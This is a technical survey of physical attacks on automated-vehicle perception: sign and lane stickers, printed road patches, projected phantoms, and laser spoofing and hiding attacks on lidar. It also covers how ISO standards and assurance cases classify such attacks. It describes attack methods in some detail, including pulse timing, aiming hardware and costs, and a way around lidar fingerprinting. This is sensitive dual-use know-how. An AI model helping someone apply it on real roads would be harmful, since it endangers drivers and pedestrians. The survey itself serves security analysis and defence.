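# Physical attacks on vehicle perception and the limits of asset-based cybersecurity analysis

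## Vehicle perception and the engineering processes that protect it

In a physical perception attack, someone outside a vehicle deliberately changes what its sensors receive, without entering its networks or computers. The attacker may alter the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign, or may send light, sound or radio waves straight at a sensor. These attacks matter because automated vehicles, and many ordinary cars with driver assistance, steer and brake according to what their sensors measure. Carmakers have separate engineering processes for faults, inadequate performance and attackers, each with its own international standard. It is not obvious which process covers an attacker who never touches the vehicle.

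A road patch is printed and placed on the road surface to make a lane-centring system steer a vehicle out of its lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed one that looks like a dirty road repair and leaves the painted lane lines unchanged.

### From the sensor to the steering

Most automated vehicles work in a three-stage chain that engineers call sense, plan, act. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), call the stages perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of which objects surround the vehicle, what kind they are and how they are moving. Planning uses that description to locate the vehicle, predict what other road users will do and choose a path. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands, which small on-board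 computers called electronic control units carry out.

Each stage relies on the output of the one before it. The planner does not check the camera image to confirm that the car ahead exists. If perception reports a stationary car that isn't there, hard braking is the correct response to that report, so the vehicle brakes hard even though the two stages after perception are working properly.

Lane centring is a small version of the same chain. It is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, meaning that the system steers while an attentive driver remains ready to take over. As Sato and colleagues describe it, a neural network first finds the lane lines in the front camera's image. A control program then computes a desired path, typically midway between the lines, and the steering angle needed to follow it. The actuation step converts that angle into small steering changes, each capped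 in size. The road patch corrupts only the lane detection, so the control program, working as designed, computes a path for a lane of the wrong shape.

The sensors measure different things, so what an attacker has to imitate also differs. A camera records the light that reaches it as a flat image. Software then infers what the scene contains, usually with a neural network that outputs a box around each likely object, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and capture fine detail, including paint and print, which makes them the natural sensor for signs and lane markings, but they perform poorly in low light.

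Lidar emits pulses of infrared laser light and times their reflections. A pulse that returns after a time *t* has travelled to an object and back at the speed of light *c*, so the object is *ct*/2 away. A delay of 400 nanoseconds corresponds to about 60 metres, and a false return that arrives ten nanoseconds early places a point about 1.5 metres too close. Lidar combines many distance measurements into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the vehicle.

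Automotive radar uses radio waves and usually measures the echo's delay indirectly. It transmits a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily, and multiplies the echo by the outgoing signal. The outgoing frequency has risen while the echo was travelling, so the product contains a beat at the difference between the two frequencies. For a stationary object, a larger difference means a greater distance. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, extracts the range, and the shift between successive chirps gives the object's speed. Radar works well in fog and rain but resolves less detail than a camera or lidar.

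Ultrasonic sensors, used in parking aids, measure distances of up to a few metres from the echoes of sound pitched above human hearing. Motion sensors track the vehicle's own movement, with accelerometers measuring acceleration and gyroscopes measuring rotation. Together they form an inertial measurement unit, which lets the vehicle keep estimating its position when satellite navigation drops out. Most of these motion sensors are tiny mechanical structures etched in silicon, and they resonate as all such structures do. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, another survey of the same type, that sound near the resonant frequency can shake the structure and produce a strong false signal.

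Many vehicles combine data from several sensors, a practice called sensor fusion. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before any object detection. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software then matches the results, for example by treating a camera box and a projected lidar box as one object when their overlap exceeds a threshold. Fusion makes an attack harder for someone who can fool only one sensor, but Khan and colleagues point out that the rule for reconciling conflicting sensors can itself be attacked. Fusion also helps only where a second sensor measures the same feature. Production lane-centring systems, for example, relied mainly on front cameras to find the lane when Sato and colleagues wrote in 2020.

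In *SoK*, a survey that follows sensor errors through the whole processing chain, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that a disturbance matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages and changes what the vehicle physically does. For example, a false object that appears in one camera frame and vanishes in the next may never affect braking.

### Why a sensor cannot authenticate light or sound

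A computer can check where a message came from if it shares a secret key with the sender. The sender uses the key to compute a short code from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the codes match. Someone without the key cannot alter the message and produce a matching code. This method cannot authenticate what a camera sees of the road, because a road surface has no key and the light it reflects carries no mark of origin, whether the surface is an ordinary repair or a pattern printed by an attacker.

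Sensor data can be authenticated only after it has been digitized. Xiao and colleagues describe a modern sensor as a sequence of parts: a transducer converts the physical stimulus into a weak analogue voltage or current, conditioning circuits amplify, filter and digitize it, and a communication interface transmits the result. Cryptography can protect the digitized data but not the analogue signal that produced it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write that even with secure digital links, "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself". *Sensor Security* (2022) also attributes the weakness to analogue signals that reach the sensor unencrypted from the environment.

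*SensorGuard-RV* (2026) describes cryptographic hardware that guards sensor data on its way into a small processor, so that other software cannot read or issue the sensor's transactions. Its trust model assumes that the accelerometer and its wiring on the circuit board can be trusted, which is a reasonable starting point if the concern is malicious software. But a tone that shook the accelerometer would presumably produce a false reading, which the hardware would then deliver unaltered.

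Active sensors, which emit a signal and detect its return, are a partial exception. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) applies challenge-response authentication, an idea from computer security, to these sensors. In outline, the sensor varies its emission unpredictably and checks that the echo varies to match. An attacker who cannot anticipate the change will struggle to reproduce it. The method cannot be used with a camera that relies on ambient light, because the camera has no emission to vary. Even a perfect check would establish only that a real surface returned the pulse, so a cardboard obstacle that someone has left in the road would pass it.

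Whether a measurement counts as false depends on the definition used. Xiao and colleagues say a measurement has integrity if it correctly reflects the physical quantity that the sensor is designed to measure. A tone that makes a stationary gyroscope report rotation violates integrity. The road patch arguably does not, because the camera correctly records the dark and light marks on the road and the error arises when the neural network interprets them.

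Surveys of sensor security limit their scope accordingly. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen study only attacks that leave the measured quantity unchanged, so heating a temperature sensor with an open flame is out of scope. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples, which are objects or patterns made to mislead a machine-learning system, because these do not exploit the sensor hardware. Both surveys would therefore exclude the road patch. The term "physical perception attack" is broader, covering both altered scenes and injected signals, since in both cases the attacker manipulates what the sensor receives. It excludes forged digital messages, such as false tyre-pressure readings sent by radio, which cryptography can stop.

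### Three processes for three causes of harm

Carmakers divide vehicle safety work by the cause of harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) sets out this division in a table at the front of its standard ISO 21448. The ISO 26262 series covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities.

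Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction may come from a random hardware failure, such as a broken connection in the steering controller, or a systematic fault, such as a programming error present in every car of a model. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which identifies what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and sets safety goals in response. Under ISO 26262, they assume that a function would be safe if it worked as intended.

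A car can misread the road even when its camera is intact and its software is free of faults. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 calls a gap in specification or performance a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency in this example is the system's poor accuracy. The standard applies to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and excludes cybersecurity threats.

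Cybersecurity engineering addresses deliberate attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. ISO wrote it jointly with SAE International, an association of engineers. In its risk method, the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), analysts identify assets, which are things of value whose compromise could lead to damage. They then assess how an attacker might compromise those assets, how easily, and with what consequences. The method readily covers, for example, an intruder who enters through a car's mobile data connection and sends false steering commands over its internal network.

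### How engineers write the argument down

Someone eventually has to judge whether all this analysis shows that a vehicle is fit for the road. An assurance case is a document that presents the argument for this, setting out claims about a system, the supporting evidence and the reasoning that connects them. A safety case is an argument that the system is acceptably safe in a given context, and a security case is an argument for its security properties. Mohamad (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, notes that carmakers already knew safety cases from ISO 26262 when ISO/SAE 21434 began to require the equivalent for cybersecurity.

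Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. An invented fragment of a case for lane centring might contain the following.

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Lane centring is acceptably safe on marked motorways |
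| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | Definition of "marked motorway" |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | Argue over each identified cause of wrong steering |
| Assumption | A statement left without support on purpose | All credible causes have been identified |
| Goal | A supporting claim | Camera failure does not lead to wrong steering |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Report of the camera-failure tests |
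| Away goal | A claim repeated from another part of the case | No outsider can send steering commands over the vehicle network (security module) |

Goals are drawn as rectangles, strategies as parallelograms and solutions as circles. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads point to context and assumptions. The arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself.

An away goal lets the safety team rely on a claim that the security team has argued in its own module, without breaking the claim down again. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, whoever draws the link also asserts that the claim's context is consistent with the context and assumptions of the argument that uses it. This is easy to get wrong. The claim in the table concerns commands sent over the network, and a reader who took it as a claim about attackers in general would overestimate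 what the security team had argued.

The assumption in the table deserves the same suspicion. If nobody thought to list a printed pattern on the road as a cause of wrong steering, the strategy does not cover it, but the diagram still looks complete. The working group states that GSN documents an asserted argument but does not establish that the argument is true.

Some engineering process has to identify the road patch as a risk, but it is unclear which one. Functional safety seems not to apply, because no component has failed. The lane detector performs badly on an unusual surface, as it might over a botched repair, which suggests a SOTIF problem. Yet a person laid the patch to cause a crash, which suggests a cybersecurity problem, although the attacker never entered any of the electronic systems that cybersecurity engineering protects. Whether such an attack belongs to cybersecurity, safety,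 both or neither depends on the wording of the standards and on how engineers apply them.

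## Attacks that change what the road looks like

Between 2017 and 2020, research groups misled camera-based systems with stickers on a stop sign, stickers on a road, a printed road patch and projected images. They tested systems ranging from a home-built image classifier to a Tesla steering itself through an intersection, so their success rates cannot be compared directly. Sign stickers, one of the most studied of these attacks, usually failed in later tests on commercial cars.

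### How a pattern misleads a network

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each possible label, such as "stop" or "speed limit 45", and outputs the label with the highest score. Training makes the scores accurate for photographs like those in the training set. It guarantees little about unusual images, and someone with a copy of the network can search for images that it misclassifies. The search calculates which small pixel changes would raise the score of a wrong label, makes them and repeats. Researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example. When the image is edited digitally, the changes can be too faint for a person to see.

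Changes that faint may not survive on a real road. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that a camera may not register them, that printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and that an attacker can alter a sign but not the background behind it. The car also moves, so the sign's apparent size and angle change from frame to frame. Their method therefore searches for a single pattern that works across many views. In simplified form, it minimizes this sum:

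(average of *J* over all views) + *λ* × (size of the pattern) + (penalty for unprintable colours)

Here *J* measures how far the network's output is from the wrong label the attacker wants, and *λ* sets how heavily the search penalizes a conspicuous pattern. The views include photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, and digitally altered copies. Because the search minimizes an average, a pattern can do well overall and still fail at some distances. This matters for a car that needs to read the sign correctly only once.

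### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had built the classifier themselves, and it recognized 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. They photographed the sign in the laboratory from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier gave the wrong label every time. Some margins were thin, such as at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the speed limit scored 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. A design that imitated graffiti lettering succeeded in only two-thirds of the positions.

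For the road test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth video frame. The classifier gave the stickered sign the speed-limit label in 84.8% of those frames and read an unaltered sign correctly in all of them. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, gave the wrong speed limit in 87.5% of frames.

These tests did not use any car's own software. The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, whereas a car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, which requires a different kind of network called an object detector. When they cropped less carefully, the first classifier still failed to read "stop" about 90% of the time but gave the intended speed limit only 70% of the time. A reply published the same year was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical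 adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs had consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and claimed to be the first demonstration of its kind.

### Lane stickers on a Tesla

Cars often use sign recognition only to inform the driver, but they use lane detection to steer. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests that Keen Security Lab, the security team of the Chinese technology company Tencent, ran on a Tesla Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1.

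The team first tried to make a lane line disappear. Patches around the left-hand line of a real road removed it from the car's display, but were so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed them. In digital tests, fainter changes had almost no effect. The researchers concluded that the lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

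A system that handles poor markings well might also accept marks that are not lane lines. The team added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network reported a lane with high confidence. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection and drove across with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring function, switched on. The car followed the stickers as if they continued its right-hand lane line. From the middle of the intersection, it treated the real left-hand line as its right-hand one and steered into the oncoming lane. The paper does not report the number of trials, so the test shows that the failure could happen but not how often.

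Tesla disputed the test's relevance. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* quotes a spokesperson who called the attack unrealistic "given that a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time". The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* quotes a company statement adding that the researchers had changed the physical environment around the car. That is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether a car should cope with such a change. Whether a driver can easily override Autopilot depends on how much time the driver has, which Tencent's team did not measure.

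FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* reported that experts placed the test outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. One trade article is weak evidence about an industry, but it shows that some specialists in 2019 did not consider stickers on a road a cybersecurity matter.

### The road patch and the steering loop

Lane centring runs in a closed loop. The camera image determines the steering, which moves the car and changes the next image. The loop normally corrects mistakes. If the lane detector is wrong in one frame and right in the next, the car barely moves before the steering returns to normal.

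Sato and colleagues calculated how much a single bad frame could affect steering in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in many cars. On the vehicles they studied, OpenPilot limits the change in steering angle to 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Even if one frame made OpenPilot request a 90-degree change, the steering could turn by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived, and at 45 mph the car would move sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

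The error becomes dangerous when it persists. A steadily increasing steering angle turns the car faster and faster, moving it sideways as well as forwards. At constant speed, and while the angles remain small, the sideways displacement grows with the cube of the elapsed time. OpenPilot's limit allows the steering angle to change by up to 22.5 degrees in 0.9 seconds, which is enough to take a car out of its lane.

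The attacker's pattern therefore has to keep working as the car's drift changes the camera's view of it. Sato and colleagues included a simple mathematical model of the car's motion in their search for a pattern. At each step they estimated where the car would have gone, redrew the camera image from that position and adjusted the pattern. With a 36-metre patch, this method succeeded in every scenario, while a pattern optimized for a single frame succeeded in half. With a 12-metre patch, the success rates were 66% and zero. White lines painted over the same 12 metres, a stronger version of the Tencent stickers, succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios on these roads, which already had lane markings.

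The main experiment digitally added patches to 40 ten-second recordings of real driving in California, half from highways and half from local roads. Each recording was used twice, once with a patch designed to push the car left and once with a patch designed to push it right, which made 80 scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it moved the car far enough to cross the lane boundary (0.735 metres on a highway, 0.285 on a local road) within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used average for drivers' reaction time to a road hazard. The least visible patches succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, in 0.903 seconds on average. More visible ones succeeded every time, in just under 0.89 seconds.

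On those averages, a driver who noticed the deviation as soon as it began would respond about 1.6 seconds too late. A driver might become suspicious of the patch itself and take over earlier. In a user study with 100 participants, fewer than a quarter chose to take over before the attack took effect, even with the most visible version. Choosing to take over is easier in a study than in traffic, so the share of drivers who would intervene on the road is probably no higher.

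The researchers tested the patch on a scale model and in simulation, but did not drive a car over a full-size one. To check that a printed pattern still works through a real camera, they built a paper road at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at it. With the patch, OpenPilot's steering output was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had predicted. Without it, the output was 0.9 degrees to the right. In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions they tried.

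Their last test used a real 2019 Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The researchers fed the false lane shape into the software directly after the lane detector, so the experiment did not test whether a patch would fool the detector. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. The Camry's other safety systems helped little once the detected lane was wrong. The lane-departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane detector. The forward-collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the researchers never saw the automatic emergency brake engage.

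### Projected phantoms

An attacker does not need to search for a special pattern if an ordinary picture works. Tencent's researchers had already started a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing a textured image on a television screen in view of the car's camera. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) tested "phantoms", flat images that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as real objects. The tests used a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware and a Mobileye 630, a camera device that warns the driver but does not control the car.

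*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* describes how researchers at Ben-Gurion University made a Tesla brake by projecting a human figure onto the road. A projected road sign made a Mobileye device report a false speed limit. These first projections worked at night, when they were visible. The researchers then inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road.

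The sign could work even when shown for a fraction of a second. Nassi and colleagues give 0.125 seconds for the billboard demonstration on the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news summary, says 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and 0.125 seconds the Mobileye. The shorter Tesla figure may come from one successful demonstration, and the longer one may be the time needed to fool the car reliably.

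A phantom exploits a different weakness from the road patch. The network correctly labels the image on the billboard as a stop sign, as a person would, but the system fails to establish whether the sign is a solid object at the roadside and applies to traffic. Training a network to resist adversarial patterns would not obviously help with that.

All four attacks left the target vehicle's hardware, software and data links exactly as they were.

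| Attack | What the attacker changes | What changes inside the target vehicle | Wrong output | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign stickers | The face of a sign | Nothing | Sign label: a speed limit instead of "stop" | Two classifiers built by the researchers |
| Lane stickers | The road surface at an intersection | Nothing | Position of a lane line | Tesla Model S, 2018 software |
| Road patch | The road surface within a marked lane | Nothing | Shape of the lane lines | OpenPilot, on recorded drives, in miniature and in simulation |
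| Projected phantom | Light falling on the road, or the picture on a billboard | Nothing | A pedestrian or sign that does not exist | Tesla Model X and Mobileye 630 |

Preparing an attack can still involve breaking into a vehicle. Tencent's team studied the lane detector by taking full control of the Autopilot computer in its own test car, although the stickers would work on a car nobody had tampered with. Sato and colleagues assume an attacker who buys or rents the same model as the victim's, works out how its software behaves and records a drive along the chosen road. To insert a phantom into a billboard advertisement, an attacker might have to break into the billboard's computer, but would not need access to the car's.

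### Altered signs in front of commercial cars

By 2024, researchers had published several ways of hiding signs from detectors but had rarely tried them on production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on four recent models. They did not identify the four, but said they were among five cars: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024.

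The team reproduced three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and printed stickers meant to make a car miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimized each pattern against one of two publicly available detectors and relied on transfer, meaning that a pattern that fools one network may also fool another. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs and one read both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. With three methods and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times.

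Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two succeeded in every run, and both involved the stop-sign function of the car that also read speed limits. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. One of the three methods had worked on an unidentified commercial vehicle in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

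The result undermines any claim that a published sticker will fool cars in general, but it does not show that the cars resist sign attacks. Two different sets of stickers each made one car miss a stop sign every time, which the team reported to the manufacturer. All the patterns came from research detectors, and someone who could study a particular car, as Tencent's team did, might do better. The tests took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues measured success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so their figures do not cover braking or any other movement.

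### The effect of remembering a sign

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign that was no longer there. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still in place. These cars had stored the sign's type and location and discarded them only after passing the spot, which the researchers call spatial memorization. Ordinary object tracking retains a detection for about three seconds at most.

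Memory makes a sign harder to hide, because the car needs only one clear view to store it. Suppose a car has *m* independent opportunities to store a sign while approaching it, and an attack defeats the detector with probability *x* each time. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is *x*^*m*. The chance of planting a false sign, which has to succeed only once, is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. If *x* is 50% and there are five opportunities, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and planting about 97%.

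The older attacks look much less effective under this calculation. Wang and colleagues tested Eykholt and colleagues' method against a detector that the attacker fully knew. It hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, including nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres. For a car with memory, they estimated an overall success rate of 6.6%. The independence assumption probably makes such estimates too low, since a sticker that works in one view is likely to work in the next, similar one.

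Memory of signs cannot fully explain why the commercial cars did so well, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Wang and colleagues suggest only that memory may be a major factor. Differences between the cars' networks and the research detectors presumably matter too.

The same design may make false signs more effective, because if a car stores a sign after a brief view, a phantom on a billboard could keep influencing the car after the picture disappears. For one published method, Wang and colleagues calculated that a false stop sign would succeed 64.2% of the time against detectors the attacker had not studied, compared with 12.4% for hiding a real one. Both figures come from research detectors, and the researchers did not show false signs to the four cars.

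### What the tests leave open on production vehicles

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three newer designs for altering the scene. Reflective patches are inconspicuous by day but disrupt sign recognition when headlights strike them at night. Light-emitting diodes flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera that captures its image line by line records stripes across the sign. Posters that blend into the road surface make camera-based detectors report objects that do not exist. Gupta and Passerone note that the posters' designers validated them physically, but a successful test on a detector is weaker evidence than a test on a complete car, as the commercial sign results showed.

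The Tesla tests are stronger in this respect because production cars steered or braked in response to an altered scene. But they used hardware and software from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show how a current Tesla would respond to the same stickers or projections. The study of newer cars covered sign displays, and its low success rates don't apply to lane centring, where the attacker has to bend a detected line over many frames instead of suppressing a detection.

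The evidence for the road patch does not include a complete run in which a production car encounters a full-size printed patch at normal speed and leaves its lane. Sato and colleagues could not attempt one safely or legally on a public road, had no access to a private test track, and could not engage OpenPilot on their Camry below 28 mph. They did not test any other manufacturer's lane centring. Patterns made for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average, which suggests that they may transfer to other systems, but all the versions came from the same developer.

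## Attacks that send false signals to sensors

An attacker can aim light, sound or radio waves at a vehicle's sensors without altering the road. Researchers have used lasers to make lidars detect walls that did not exist and miss pedestrians. They have also used sound to make motion sensors register false movement. The evidence is most complete for lidar, which one team attacked on a car travelling at 60 km/h.

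### How a laser moves a lidar point

A lidar computes a point's distance as *ct*/2, where *t* is the pulse's round-trip time, so an extra delay of 66.7 nanoseconds makes the point appear 10 metres further away. An attacker can exploit this by firing a laser pulse of the same wavelength at the lidar, strong enough to overpower the genuine reflection. The false pulse changes only the point's distance, because the lidar takes the direction from where it was aiming when it sent its own pulse.

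The simplest method is to send the lidar's own pulse back. If the attacker stands 10 metres from the lidar, the pulse reaches the attacker's device after 33.3 nanoseconds. If the device returns it at once, the lidar receives it after 66.7 nanoseconds and records a point at 10 metres. Any delay in the device puts the point further away, so this method cannot create a false obstacle between the attacker and the car.

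A false point at 5 metres requires a pulse that arrives 33.3 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. Light takes that long to travel the 10 metres from the attacker to the lidar, so the attacker has to fire at the same instant as the lidar, before the lidar's pulse reaches the attacker. The attacker can do this only by predicting when the lidar will fire. In a synchronized attack, a light detector registers the lidar's beam as it sweeps past, and the attacker's electronics use the known scan pattern to time the false pulses.

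Petit and colleagues relayed pulses in this simple way in 2015, from one metre away. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) notes that their equipment cost little. Shin and colleagues introduced synchronized spoofing in 2017 but could inject only about ten points. Cao and colleagues injected about 60 in 2019 and found that so few points rarely fooled a machine-learning object detector unless they were well arranged. They therefore searched for an arrangement that the detector would mistake for an obstacle. They claimed a success rate of 75%.

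### Measurements on nine lidars

Those early experiments each tested only one lidar model, such as the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine lidars released between 2016 and 2021 to test whether the results held more widely.

Using better lenses and electronics, researchers injected more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16 lidar from up to 10 metres away, across more than 80 degrees of its view. A car close in front produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker with this equipment could fake the whole car without exploiting a weakness in the detector. Position errors were about 10 centimetres within one scan and 35 centimetres between scans.

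The VLP-16 was also the only lidar on which the team could inject a chosen shape. The Velodyne VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse created a pair of points at the same distance. On newer models, features meant to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another also obstructed the attack.

Timing randomization varies the interval between firings so that the attacker cannot predict the next one. An unpredictable shift of 100 nanoseconds displaces a false point by 15 metres, and because the shift differs from point to point, the false points scatter instead of forming the shape of a car. Pulse fingerprinting gives each measurement a signature. The Hesai XT32 sends a pair of pulses and apparently rejects returns with the wrong gap between them. The researchers inferred this from recorded signals because they had no official documentation. Random pulses sometimes matched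 the gap by chance but produced only 113 points.

To test how the features affected object detection, the team added the measured errors to simulated scans of a false car up to 14 metres ahead. The detectors reported the false car in 80% to 100% of scenes without randomization, but randomization cut the attack's average success rate to between 16% and 34% for five detector designs trained on the same data.

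The training data mattered even more. When the team trained one design on different datasets, the average attack success rate under randomization ranged from 10% to 100%. The most easily fooled version could recognize a car from as few as ten points, so scattering the false points hardly helped. That sensitivity also made it better at finding a real car after an attack had removed most of the car's points. A sensor feature that works well with one detector may therefore do little for another.

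### Making real objects disappear

Hiding a real object can be more dangerous than faking one, because the car may drive into it. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits a filter found in most lidars. The filter discards measurements at very short range because they are unreliable. The attacker times each false pulse so that a point on a real pedestrian appears to lie within that range, and the filter deletes the point. The attack needs synchronization, so it fails against timing randomization and fingerprinting.

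Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues developed an alternative called high-frequency removal, which needs no synchronization. The attacker fires about a million pulses per second, faster than the target lidar does, so a pulse reaches the lidar within a microsecond of every firing. In a microsecond, light can travel to an object 150 metres away and back, so each affected point jumps to a random distance between 0 and 150 metres. This turns a pedestrian's outline into noise that the detector cannot recognize as a person.

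In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from a detector for more than ten seconds. The researchers then simulated a vehicle controlled by Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, as it approached another car at 40 km/h. When the attack began 18 metres or more from the other car, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs with each of three lidars, including one with timing randomization. When the attack began at 10 metres, the vehicle almost never crashed, presumably because it was already braking.

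The XT32's fingerprinting prevented every crash. The attack still hid the car in up to 32% of single-scan tests, but the researchers think it was hidden too rarely to defeat the software that tracks objects from one scan to the next.

### Hitting a lidar on a moving car

A stationary lidar is easy to attack. Earlier attempts on moving vehicles had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes one of these attempts, PLA-LiDAR, which attacked one vehicle from another, but the two drove in parallel and a person aimed the laser by hand.

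Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that automatically aims a laser at a vehicle's lidar (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses the target by 1.7 metres. In an indoor comparison, software using an ordinary camera could not find a lidar even 10 metres away. The device instead uses an infrared camera, in which the target lidar's own laser appears as a bright spot. A motor then turns the attack laser in steps of 0.088 degrees, or about 15 centimetres at 100 metres, and two wide beams cover the remaining error.

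The purpose-built parts cost about $2,300. Laboratory equipment added more than $11,000, although the researchers expected a cheaper signal generator to cut this considerably. The device adjusts its aim only horizontally, so the attacker needs a straight, flat road and must know the lidar's height.

The team also found a way past fingerprinting. Any check on the gap between two pulses has to tolerate a small error. If the tolerance is *τ* and the attacker's pulses are *T* apart, the expected chance of a match is

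min(1, *τ*/*T*)

The attack should always succeed once *T* is as short as *τ*. For the XT32, this required 24 million pulses per second, a spacing of about 42 nanoseconds. A laser pulsing continuously at that rate overheats and becomes too weak to overpower the real reflection. The adaptive version therefore fires only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden, leaving the laser off about 97% of the time. In stationary tests, it removed 96% of the XT32's points in the target area and all of those from the Hesai AT128, another lidar with fingerprinting. The non-adaptive attack never removed more than about 20% from either.

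In the driving tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. The attack device stood 10 metres from the pedestrian and up to 110 metres from the car. The table compares the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian during attacks at 60 km/h with the share in runs without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
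|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

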